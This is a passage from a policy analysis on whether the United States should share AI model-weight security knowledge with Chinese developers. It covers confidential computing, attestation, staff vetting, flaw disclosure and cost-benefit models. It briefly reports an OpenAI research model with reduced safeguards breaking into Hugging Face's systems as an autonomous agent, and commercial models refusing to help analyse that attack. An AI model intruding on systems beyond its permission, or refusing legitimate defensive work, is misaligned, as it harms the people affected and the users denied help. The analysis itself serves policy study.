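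*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Huawei researchers in Zurich, describes a design of this kind for the company's own AI chips. The model's owner sends the weights in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them only after cutting off the host computer's access to the memory the chip is about to use. The chip also checks that nobody has altered the list of operations it will perform, and it encrypts the results before letting the host computer read that memory again. The protection slowed one small model by 0.91% and a model with 8 billion weights by 0.028%.

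The *SL5 Standard* cites this design as one of two promising approaches to a gap in current commercial chips, so a US group working with Anthropic and OpenAI has already learned something from Huawei.

The design is a long way from protecting a leading model. Dhar and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many. They also left out attacks that infer secrets from indirect signs such as a chip's timing or power use. Their paper is good evidence that a Chinese company understands the subject, but it doesn't show that any Chinese developer protects its models this way.

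Researchers have published other defences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a scheme for moving a developer from SL3 towards SL4 by making a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The detailed design of a chip on sale is more sensitive, because it could help a rival build a better chip and find faults in the original.

### Proving protection without showing the weights

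Two rivals might want to check each other's security without letting anyone inspect the weights. In one method, called remote attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the fingerprint with the key. An outsider can then compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. A match shows that a genuine chip is running the approved software, but reveals nothing about the weights.

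Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting one party prove a statement to another without revealing the information that makes it true. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues against admitting an adversary to a joint AI project because of the risk of espionage and theft, but describes remote monitoring of AI with such proofs as promising. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special devices on which one state could run another's model without being able to alter it, spread it or remove its safeguards.

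Sharing the general methods would help both countries and give a thief very little. The methods also provide less assurance than a worried government might want. Attestation can show that one set of chips is properly securing one copy of the weights, but it can't show that no employee has another copy on a laptop. Checking for other copies would require inspectors or access to company records, and either would reveal far more about the company's defences.

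### Staff and configuration

The *SL5 Standard* sorts employees into five levels by access. Vetting ranges from basic background checks to interviews with the employees and people who know them. The most sensitive operations need two authorised people. The full criteria are in a separate document. Gekker and colleagues want the US government to support deeper checks into matters such as debts and foreign contacts, because ordinary commercial checks rarely go beyond criminal records and previous jobs.

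China's government has its own ways of vetting people for secret work, so a Chinese developer could ask officials at home for much of what it needs to know about vetting staff. The general rules would be of some use to a company that had never needed them. A foreign intelligence service would gain more from the exact criteria, which could help it choose recruits who would pass, and still more from a list of the people with access to the weights. Rivals should not share the criteria or the list with each other.

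A company's actual configuration is the clearest case for secrecy. It includes the network layout, the products protecting the network, the alarm settings and the number of copies of the weights. These details would show a thief what to expect, but a Chinese developer would learn little about defence from them because its own network is different.

Companies generally publish their security goals rather than this kind of detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2 for some dangerous models and explains in a footnote that it has adopted RAND's goals but not the concrete measures. Such a statement helps attackers very little, though customers may find it frustratingly vague.

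### Flaws and the people who exploit them

Microsoft has shared knowledge of software flaws with Chinese companies. Its Active Protections Program gives selected security companies early notice of flaws in its products so that they can protect their customers. According to the US think tank FDD (2025), Microsoft notified participants, including Chinese companies, of a flaw in its SharePoint software three times between 24 June and 7 July 2025. Microsoft concluded that Chinese hackers began breaking into SharePoint servers on 7 July. They used the same flaw to enter the systems of at least half a dozen US government agencies.

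The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one, since the hackers could have learned of the flaw another way. Microsoft investigated whether a leak had led to the attacks and, in July, cut back early notices to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025).

China is one of those countries. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business there must report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The rule covers products they use as well as products they make. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. That team's database is open to partners including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chambers'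 *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists the 48-hour deadline.

If a US developer warned Alibaba about a flaw in networking software that both companies used, Alibaba could repair its own systems, but Chinese rules would also require it to report the flaw. Chinese intelligence could then use the flaw against American companies that had not yet fixed it. The reporting requirement applies to flaws in products, so it might not cover a mistake in how the US developer had set up its own network, though officials could still ask Alibaba about that. US export rules on cybersecurity create another difficulty. The law firm Linklaters notes that multinational companies would struggle to meet the timing requirements of both these rules and the Chinese reporting rules.

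Microsoft still shares some information with companies that have to report flaws. It gives them general information six hours before it publicly releases a fix, and never gives them code that demonstrates the flaw. Trusted partners that don't have to report flaws can get guidance five days ahead. A similar arrangement for weight security could warn Chinese developers only after US developers had made their own fixes, which would remove most of the danger of sharing and some of the benefit.

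What the United States would give away by sharing intelligence on attackers depends on who the attackers are. A description of how a criminal group works could help defenders in both countries. But if the hackers work for the Chinese state, Beijing would learn from the description which of its operations the United States has noticed.

### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, improve the rival's AI in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They assess these risks for broad areas of research and do not assess weight security separately.

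Weight security is unlikely to make AI more capable, and the strictest measures could even slow developers down. The *SL5 Standard* would require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, and warns that this might make it impractical to train a model across several sites.

Sharing weight-security knowledge could help the rival's business, though it would not directly improve the rival's models. Gekker and colleagues point out that confidential computing lets a developer run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own. With good enough protection, Alibaba could install Qwen4-Max on a foreign bank's servers without exposing the weights, if Beijing granted an export licence. Alibaba would then have another way to earn money from closed models, and less reason to publish their weights.

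Exposing sensitive information is a much more serious risk in discussions of weight security than in most safety research, because they are about secrets from the start. Two teams testing whether a model gives biased answers, for example, don't need to discuss anything secret. At the highest security level, the discussion also touches on how governments protect themselves, since the *SL5 Standard* borrows from the rules for buildings where US agencies handle intelligence. An American who explained how to improve on those rules might reveal weaknesses in places far more sensitive than a data centre.

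The fourth risk is that a partner could exploit the joint work. It could hide a backdoor in a jointly built checking system and use it to fake compliance, or take note of a data centre's locks while visiting to inspect its chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. This would help with shared software, but it wouldn't limit what a visitor sees.

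### Common standards and private defences

Bucknall and colleagues would keep each company's own measures confidential but let rivals share high-level standards, including standards for cryptography and for outside checks of a developer's security. They base these checks on nuclear inspections. They also suggest common specifications for how other equipment communicates with secure hardware that holds weights.

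The proposal is sensible, but Bucknall and colleagues' general case for it is weaker than it looks. They rate shared protocols as one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on because writing a protocol means codifying what both sides already know. That is true of a document like RAND's list of security levels, but less so of new cryptography for models with trillions of weights, which nobody yet knows how to do well. Joint research would create new knowledge, and researchers might have to explain their existing systems to make progress.

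They also acknowledge that governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests, but they regard Chinese misuse of these bodies as the exception. For weight security, though, a single bad standard could be very harmful, since every company that adopted it would have the same weakness. Public review is the best protection, and it would also spread whatever was useful in the standard well beyond the two countries.

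### A better-defended rival is harder to watch

Sharing good defensive advice can hurt the United States, even when the advice is no use to a thief and so seems the safest to share. If a Chinese developer uses it to improve its defences, US intelligence agencies will find it harder to learn what the developer is building. This is the loss of spying in the earlier formula.

The size of the loss depends on what the developer does with its models. If it publishes a model three months after finishing it, US agencies lose at most three months' warning. After that, anyone can download the model, remove its filters and test it. If the developer only sells access online, outsiders can measure much of what the model does, but the filters may hide its most dangerous abilities. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, or for the Chinese military, spying may be the only way to find out it exists.

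The loss of intelligence is therefore small for most of the models China has released so far. It would be larger for Qwen4-Max, and larger still for a model that DeepSeek had withheld because of its hacking ability. Helping to guard such a model would give up the most intelligence, but it would also bring the greatest benefit, because this is the model everyone should most want to keep from criminals.

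*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers whether security could be weak enough for countries to see each other's progress but strong enough to keep other groups from stealing weights. That would be roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Most of what a company needs to reach SL3 is public, so American help with it would hinder US spies only a little, and less than help with SL4 would. But a company at SL3 is exposed to every capable intelligence service, including Russia's and North Korea's, and some of those might be careless with what they stole.

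Being able to observe a rival's AI projects might also prevent dangerous misjudgements. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for a US project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If rivals can spy on the project, they may keep pace with it, but if they cannot, they may fear it enough to attack. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese project that the United States could no longer observe. The risk is small with today's coding models, but it would be much greater if either government believed the other was close to a decisive lead.

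Agreed checks could replace some of the lost intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states in such a standoff have an incentive to become more transparent and accept verification, because doing so lowers the risk of sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. But inspectors see only what the host government agrees to show them, while spies can look elsewhere. US agencies would probably want to see a verification system working before they gave up much access in exchange.

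### Defences that nobody has finished

US developers do not appear to have a complete method for protecting weights that they could share or withhold. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society about where progress in the field would matter most. Several of the priorities in the resulting agenda, published in July 2026, are defences that exist only in part.

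| Defence | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Products for running models on some commercial chips | Common ways to verify them, and protection throughout training |
| Secure weight module | A proposal and simpler devices that guard encryption keys | A working device for a large model |
| Security audits | Methods from ordinary computer security | Reliable tests for many attacks specific to AI |
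| Simulated attacks | Commercial teams that can imitate weaker attackers | A commercial team that can fully imitate a top state |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proofs about limited pieces of software | Affordable proofs for much of a data centre's software |

The secure weight module is probably several years from production. It would be a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations inside, so that other machines could send it questions and receive answers but never read the weights. Existing devices protect encryption keys in a similar way, but their chips are far simpler than those that run a large model. Leading firms estimate that casings able to resist physical tampering by a state will take between 18 months and four years to develop. Even with a finished module, a thief could use its answers to distil a similar model, and researchers have not yet found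 a general way to limit this.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, mostly with its own money. They estimate that SL5 would take five years or more and require government help. The *SL5 Standard* aims to make SL5 available sooner, in 2028 or 2029, to developers that choose it, but it lists several problems that could prevent this. For example, it leaves open whether private companies can vet their employees thoroughly enough without government powers, and whether any long-distance connection between two sites can withstand an attack by a top state. AI may speed up some of the work. Formal verification, for example, used to require a great deal of expert labour, much of which coding models can now do.

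An exchange on the strongest defences would therefore be mostly joint research. The United States might reveal which unsolved problems worry it most, but the published agenda already ranks them. The agenda doesn't cover how each problem affects a particular company, which US developers have the most reason to keep secret.

US AI companies don't have a good way to share this knowledge even with one another. Gekker and colleagues rank better sharing of threats and incidents as the field's second-highest priority, because developers may not learn of a failure at another company until the same thing happens to them. A US official who wanted to give China the best American knowledge of weight security would first have to collect it from competing companies and from intelligence agencies that have not told those companies everything they know.

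## When a rival's security protects you too

The United States may benefit when Chinese developers' weights are secure, although the case against helping to guard them assumes it does not. During the Cold War, American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on US nuclear weapons, because they wanted Soviet weapons to be equally hard to misuse. AI weights resemble nuclear weapons in some of the ways that made this sensible, but Chinese developers give many of their weights away, which no nuclear state has ever done with its warheads.

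### Locks for Soviet weapons

By the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons at bases in allied European countries, where a rogue officer or a hostile force might have seized one. In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, sent him options for fitting permissive action links to these weapons. A crash programme followed in June, according to the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

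That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech on arms control. The United States kept the details of its own locks secret, but the principle was fairly safe to share with the Soviet Union. Knowing that American weapons had coded locks did not help Soviet engineers find the codes or build a more powerful bomb.

Later locks were harder to discuss because engineers built them deep into the warhead, so a full explanation could reveal how the warhead worked. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has compared several attempts to share this technology, argues that such exchanges depend on scientists who have dealt with each other before and know what they can safely say. RAND draws a similar lesson for AI. It says earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, while a lack of contact hindered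 cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

American and Chinese weapons laboratories began regular exchanges only in the 1990s. They broke down at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing US warhead designs. The United States gave Pakistan more help after the attacks of September 2001, but mostly with guarding its nuclear sites rather than with locks on the weapons themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was one obstacle because it forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

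Americans worried that PALs would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could outweigh the protection the locks gave. If a lock halves the yearly chance that someone uses a particular weapon without authority, but its owner responds by keeping three times as many weapons ready to fire, the total risk rises by half.

RAND applies this worry to AI, warning that if Chinese AI became more trustworthy, China might use it more widely in its armed forces, including in systems that were somewhat safer but still unreliable enough to start a crisis. This is a better objection to sharing ways of making models behave well than to sharing ways of securing their weights, because securing a model's weights doesn't make it more reliable or give generals a new reason to trust it. Good security might still lead a developer to train a dangerous model it would otherwise have avoided.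 But leading US developers already train models they probably cannot protect from a capable state, which suggests weak security does not restrain developers very much.

### How weights differ from warheads

| | Nuclear weapon | Secret weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who could steal it | An insider, or an armed group that reaches the site | An insider, or a hacker in another country |
| What the owner notices | A missing weapon | Possibly nothing, since the original is still there |
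| Whether the thief can copy it | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| What protects it after the theft | The lock, until someone defeats or bypasses it | Nothing, if the thief has a readable copy |
| Whether the owner wants to keep it | Always | Only if the developer has decided not to publish |

A rival's security matters more for weights than for warheads because weights are easy to copy. A group that steals a model can sell it to a hundred others and still have it, which is impossible with a stolen bomb. Nobody can then recover all the copies, and the original owner may not know they exist.

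A PAL still protects a weapon after a thief has carried it away, but encryption protects stolen weights only if the thief copied them in encrypted form. Advice on guarding weights is therefore useful only if it helps the developer stop the theft itself.

More people could attempt the theft, too. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. A criminal group with skilled hackers and plenty of time might steal a model but lack the chips to run it. It could then sell the weights to a group that has the money and chips but no way of breaking in. Good security at the Chinese developer would stop both groups from getting the model.

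The comparison with PALs is weakest in the last row of the table. The Soviet Union wanted to control all its weapons, so American knowledge of locks was potentially useful for every one of them. Many Chinese developers, however, want anyone to be able to download their models.

### One dangerous model, three outcomes

If a Chinese company develops a model that is good at attacking hospital networks, the Chinese government can probably obtain it whatever the company decides. Neither secrecy nor good security therefore protects Americans from Beijing, but they can affect whether criminals and other governments get the model.

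If the company publishes the weights, anyone can have them that day. American security advice would then make no difference, even if the company followed it perfectly, because the weights would already be public. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says the spread of open models limits safeguards that depend on the developer.

If the company withholds the model but guards it badly, criminals have to steal the weights or find a substitute. Withholding still keeps the model from people without the skills to steal it, but it does much less to stop a capable group. If that group posts the weights online, the company will only have delayed their public release.

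If the company withholds the model and guards it well, criminals mostly have to wait for a similar model to become available. This case resembles a PAL. American security knowledge could help move a model from the second case to the third, which would make Americans safer.

The size of the benefit depends on how else criminals could get the same ability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats each route, such as theft, distillation or the release of a rival model, as having a constant yearly rate. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. The chance that a group obtains the ability within t years is

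1 − e^(−(a + b)t)

where a is the rate of theft and b the combined rate of all the other routes. The following example uses invented rates for a capable criminal group.

| What the company does | Theft rate, a | Other routes, b | Chance within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes | – | – | 100% | None |
| Withholds, guards poorly | 1 | 0.5 | 78% | 8 months |
| Withholds, guards well | 0.05 | 0.5 | 42% | 22 months |

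Withholding the model without guarding it well lowers the chance by 22 percentage points, and good security has no effect if the company publishes the model. Doing both lowers the chance by 57 points, much more than the sum of the separate effects.

Good security helps less when free models catch up quickly. If b is 2, a substitute appears after six months on average, and the group's chance of having the ability within a year is 95% with poor security and 87% with good security. That eight-point reduction might still matter, especially if software companies use the extra time to fix their products. But it is much smaller than 35 points, and six months is close to recent estimates of how far free models trail the best closed ones in hacking. The larger benefit requires other developers to hold back comparable models too, because a single company that publishes an equivalent makes the others'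 restraint ineffective.

The United States has a reason to help protect a secret Chinese model only if its theft would add substantially to what criminals can already do. A company may withhold a model simply to sell access to it, and Commey notes that developers can profit from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer. If Alibaba keeps an ordinary coding model secret to sell more cloud services, better security mainly protects Alibaba's income.

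Few Chinese models clearly meet that condition now. DeepSeek's new tiers could lead it to withhold some models, as could a refused licence under Beijing's draft export catalogue. But a company's stated policy is a weak basis for exchanging security knowledge. DeepSeek's policy summary had disappeared from its website by 4 December, a day after publication, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The removal does not show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, but anyone who wanted to hold the company to it would, for the moment, have to rely on copies that other people saved.

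### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Criminals are not the only people who wait for a withheld model. Commey's welfare model, from July 2026, sets the delay to attackers against the delay to defenders. It begins with a laboratory that has already trained a model useful to both, and asks which of four policies would be best for society:

- controlled access, with the weights kept secret
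- early copies for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate publication with built-in safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

Users fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a model or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack these options, and there are more of them when access is cheap. Defenders include the many people who maintain widely used software, often with little money and no special access to AI companies.

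Commey assumes that, if the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. Adversaries therefore wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Within a year, adversaries have a 61% chance of finding one and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the model at the start would raise both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

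This doesn't settle whether publication is better. Publication helps opportunistic attackers the most, because they had little chance of getting a substitute on their own, and an attack may do more harm than the same amount of defensive work prevents. Commey therefore adds up the benefits of access under each policy and subtracts the harm, with an extra deduction for publication because it can't be undone. Later benefits and harms count for less.

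With Commey's starting values, giving defenders early copies scored highest, at −1.067, just ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scored −1.459 and publication with minimal restrictions −1.955. The best head start for defenders was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is so close to the model's two-year maximum.

Commey then varied 13 of the inputs and compared the policies at 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 38.2% of the combinations in the highest quarter of the range for the severity of opportunistic misuse, compared with 2.5% in the lowest quarter.

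These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access won 32.3% of the combinations when Commey widened the ranges, but only 7.7% with narrower ranges.

### What the welfare model leaves out about theft

Commey does not give theft a separate rate. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes covers theft along with other routes, and the losses from disasters under controlled access cover a break-in at the laboratory along with other disasters. Both affect the results in the expected direction. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of combinations in the quarter where adversaries were slowest relative to defenders, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest. Its share also fell from 25.8% in the quarter with the lowest disaster losses to 12.7% in the quarter with the highest, so the case for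 controlled access is weaker if a laboratory cannot keep its weights secret.

The same is true of giving defenders a head start. The head start is real only if the defenders deploy their protection before the adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. With a deployment rate of m, an adversary rate of s and a head start of T years, the chance of this is

m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

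Commey's starting values are m = 2.5 and s = 0.95. With the head start of 1.72 years, the chance is about 72%. If poor security added another theft per year to the adversaries' rate, s would be 1.95 and the chance would fall to about 56%, because more of the defenders' work would come too late even though they worked just as fast.

The model's treatment of leaks is probably too optimistic. It assumes that different groups find substitutes independently, but a thief who posts weights online gives them to everyone at once. It also leaves out leaks by the defenders who receive early copies. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way, so the omission is serious for anyone who plans to share an AI model while keeping its weights secure.

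Commey acknowledges that the starting values are illustrative assumptions and that nobody has measured how long real attackers and defenders take to find adequate substitutes. Commey considers the most consequential structural assumption to be the ranking of policies by general benefit, which places publication above controlled access. The tests change the size of those advantages but not the ranking, so they cannot show what happens if, for instance, early access for defenders brings greater general benefits than publication.

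The results are also hard to apply to the United States and China because Commey's planner acts for society as a whole, not for one country. A US official might count a Chinese company's gain as a loss, and a Chinese official might do the reverse. Each government can therefore get some idea from the model of what withholding could achieve, but can't use it to decide whether to help the other's laboratories withhold.

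### Beginning with published models

American security help is valuable only for models that China withholds, so the US and China might first have to agree on which models to withhold. In an article for The Wire China, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper propose that the two countries begin their cooperation on AI with open-weight models.

Their best argument is that published models are easy to check. Chinese and American laboratories can download and test each other's open-weight models without having to trust each other's accounts or send inspectors. CAISI already tests Chinese models, and a leading Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

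Loke and Casper also think the two governments have similar interests. Both promote open models as a source of innovation, and a serious incident involving one could turn the public in either country against such models. Open models also cross borders. Hugging Face, the largest Western site for downloading them, is inaccessible in China, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41% of its downloads.

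Loke and Casper propose a modest first step and do not ask for a treaty. Experts from both countries, advised by leading developers, would meet regularly to compare their main concerns and best practices. If this went well, they could write common standards for high-risk open-weight models and later discuss limits for closed models too.

They acknowledge that each government could try to use safety standards against the other. China values open models partly because they reduce the effect of US chip controls, while US officials worry about China leading in open models. Chinese negotiators would recognize that a standard that stopped China's best models from reaching foreign customers would benefit some American companies.

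American companies would have to accept limits too. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Zhang recounts that OpenAI's researchers found the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge related to biological risks. A standard based on such a test might have applied to OpenAI before it applied to DeepSeek.

Zhang also points out that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict publication of the most capable models, even though government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised such restrictions as one of the strongest safeguards available. The working group could try to write one, but this would be difficult because tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. The experts might agree, for example, that the ability to carry out a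 complete network attack is a warning sign, and still disagree about whether a model that did not show that ability in tests was harmless.

If the proposal succeeds in getting a company to withhold a dangerous model, it also loses its main advantage, because foreign researchers can no longer download the model to check what it does. They also cannot tell whether the company is guarding it properly. An agreement that began with the most visible models would soon require the two countries to discuss secret ones, where they trust each other least. Still, agreeing on what to withhold would at least identify the models for which security advice was worth discussing, so this problem is not a reason to reject the proposal.

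Official diplomacy has begun to move in this direction, but only in general terms. On 23 July 2026 the United States and China joined the other members of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies, in supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase does not rule out publishing every model. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes it as a way to notify each other of incidents that threaten national security. Theft of dangerous weights would seem to qualify, and early warning would be useful because nobody could get the copies back.

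In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the law scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) thinks the US-China AI talks should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. This would cover both closed and open models, and it bears more directly than the incident channel on what to withhold.

### What defenders and smaller countries would lose

One objection to such an agreement is that it could hinder defenders more than attackers. A state or a wealthy criminal group can look for another way to get a dangerous ability, but a small hospital's security team may have to wait until somebody publishes a model it can afford.

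An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the objection some support. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the company's systems, and staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that they first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, so they also did not have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

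OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards during a test, as the main cause of the break-in. A US company's secret model had therefore carried out an attack that GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, helped investigate. Commey cautions that the incident does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented it. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with the commercial models on the same evidence, and nobody knows how often those models refuse legitimate defensive work.

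UK AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimates are based on advertised prices and exclude staff and equipment. A defender could use the cheaper models to test a network many more times for the same money, but an attacker would have access to the same lower prices.

Smaller countries might object even more strongly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that has built software for its hospitals or ministries on free Chinese models would not welcome an agreement between Washington and Beijing to withhold the next ones. It could still buy access online if the developer offered it, but the developer could raise the price, refuse certain requests or end the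 service. According to Guancha, DeepSeek's own policy lists less dependence on a single provider as a benefit of open weights.

These losses are smaller than they appear, because publication does not give everyone equal access. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach for most hospitals and some governments. Older and smaller models would also remain available under any realistic agreement. A country would temporarily lose the newest dangerous abilities but keep translation, programming and the other ordinary uses it probably wanted the models for.

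Defenders who need a withheld model could get special access. For emergencies, Commey suggests either a service that relaxes its restrictions for identified responders or a tested model that a trusted organisation runs on its own machines without publishing it. The second option would have let Hugging Face's staff keep their evidence private.

It would also give thieves more targets. If 50 organisations each held a copy and each had an independent 2% chance per year of losing it, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 64%. The model could be stolen even if the developer guarded its own copy perfectly. An agreement that protected defenders in this way would therefore need to cover the security of every organisation with a copy, including those outside the United States and China.

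## What each government would gain or lose by cooperating

The United States could discuss published security standards with China at little risk to its own weights, but it would gain much only if Chinese developers were keeping dangerous models secret. China's interest also depends on this, because advice on guarding weights is of little use for models whose weights developers release publicly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, though their statements did not mention stolen weights.

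### An exchange limited to public standards

Under the earlier formula, B = V(d − e) + S + A − L, a broad exchange left the United States 5 units worse off, mostly because its experts revealed things that would help a thief. Suppose instead that the two sides discuss only publicly available standards. Each side's disclosures would raise its yearly risk of theft (e) by 0.2 percentage points, compared with five points for the United States and two for China in the broad exchange. The talks would also give China no help in stealing from US companies, so A would be zero.

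The invented numbers below compare a China that publishes everything with a China that withholds its strongest models.

| Term | US, if China publishes | China, if it publishes | US, if China withholds | China, if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, value of secrets | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| d, fall in theft risk | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| e, rise in theft risk | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
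| V(d − e) | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 2.88 |
| S, safety from third parties | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A, help in stealing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, loss of spying | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, net benefit | −0.2 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 2.88 |

If China publishes everything, the narrower exchange improves the US result from −5 to −0.2, entirely because e is lower. The United States still loses slightly, since Chinese companies become a little harder to spy on and Americans are no safer in return.

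If China withholds its strongest models, the US result rises by 3. Americans gain 4 because criminals are less likely to steal a dangerous Chinese model, and lose another 1 because US agencies find it harder to learn about that model. China's result rises by 1.92, entirely because it has more secrets to protect. The two countries' benefits are then almost equal, at 2.8 for the United States and 2.88 for China, so a US government that disliked relative losses would have little reason to object. If it subtracted k for each unit by which China's gain exceeded its own, its net benefit would be 2.8 − 0.08k, which is positive if k is below 35.

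The US gain depends mainly on setting S at 4, which is too high if criminals can soon get a similar model elsewhere. In the earlier example, good security lowered a criminal group's chance of getting a dangerous ability within a year by 35 percentage points when substitutes were slow to appear, but by only 8 when they took about six months. If S shrinks in the same proportion, it falls from 4 to about 0.9, and the US result becomes −0.3.

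The exchange also has to improve Chinese security more than Chinese developers would on their own. Public standards are safe to discuss because anyone can read them, but that also means a Chinese company can study them without American help. If the exchange brought only a quarter of the assumed improvement in Chinese security, S would be 1 and L would be 0.5. The United States would then gain 1.3 and China about 0.6.

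China's higher score in the last column is not a reason for it to withhold more models. The formula measures the value of an exchange after China has chosen a release policy. If Chinese developers withheld more models, they would lose foreign users and risk having the withheld weights stolen, and better security would offset only part of that harm.

### What Washington would weigh

The risk of disclosure is low only while the conversation stays on public documents. A Chinese engineer might reasonably ask which requirement had given American companies the most trouble, and an honest answer could reveal a weakness at one of them. In the example, each additional percentage point of theft risk subtracts 1 unit from the United States' gain, so the gain of 2.8 units would disappear if the exchange raised the risk by 3 points instead of 0.2. The United States could reduce this danger by sending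 government specialists who know the standards but not any company's configuration.

The politics may be harder to manage. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok report that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and that China called the accusation groundless. These companies also build the models that Americans might want China to protect. A US administration that offered them security advice would be helping firms it had just accused of taking American technology.

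Relations were still difficult in November. The leaders were friendly when they met in Shenzhen, but the United States had just tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). After the meeting, Bessent said that a US technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). A lead may help American defenders find software flaws first, but it would not stop a criminal group from stealing a model in China.

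Someone who wants to compete hard with China can still support limited cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the US lead as large as possible, but MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that stricter controls would not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

The United States would gain most if China withheld its dangerous models, but that would be hard to ask for. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. The request would also seem inconsistent with US policy, since the administration's AI plan of July 2025 encourages open models for their "geostrategic value". Washington could more easily offer to discuss security for any model that China had chosen to withhold for its own reasons.

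The number of such models there will be is uncertain. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wrote in July that China was moving towards closing its most capable models and limiting them to approved users. The export rules Beijing drafted in October were much less restrictive, since they would allow automatic licences for open releases. For now, the US benefit would come from a handful of models at most.

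### What Beijing would weigh

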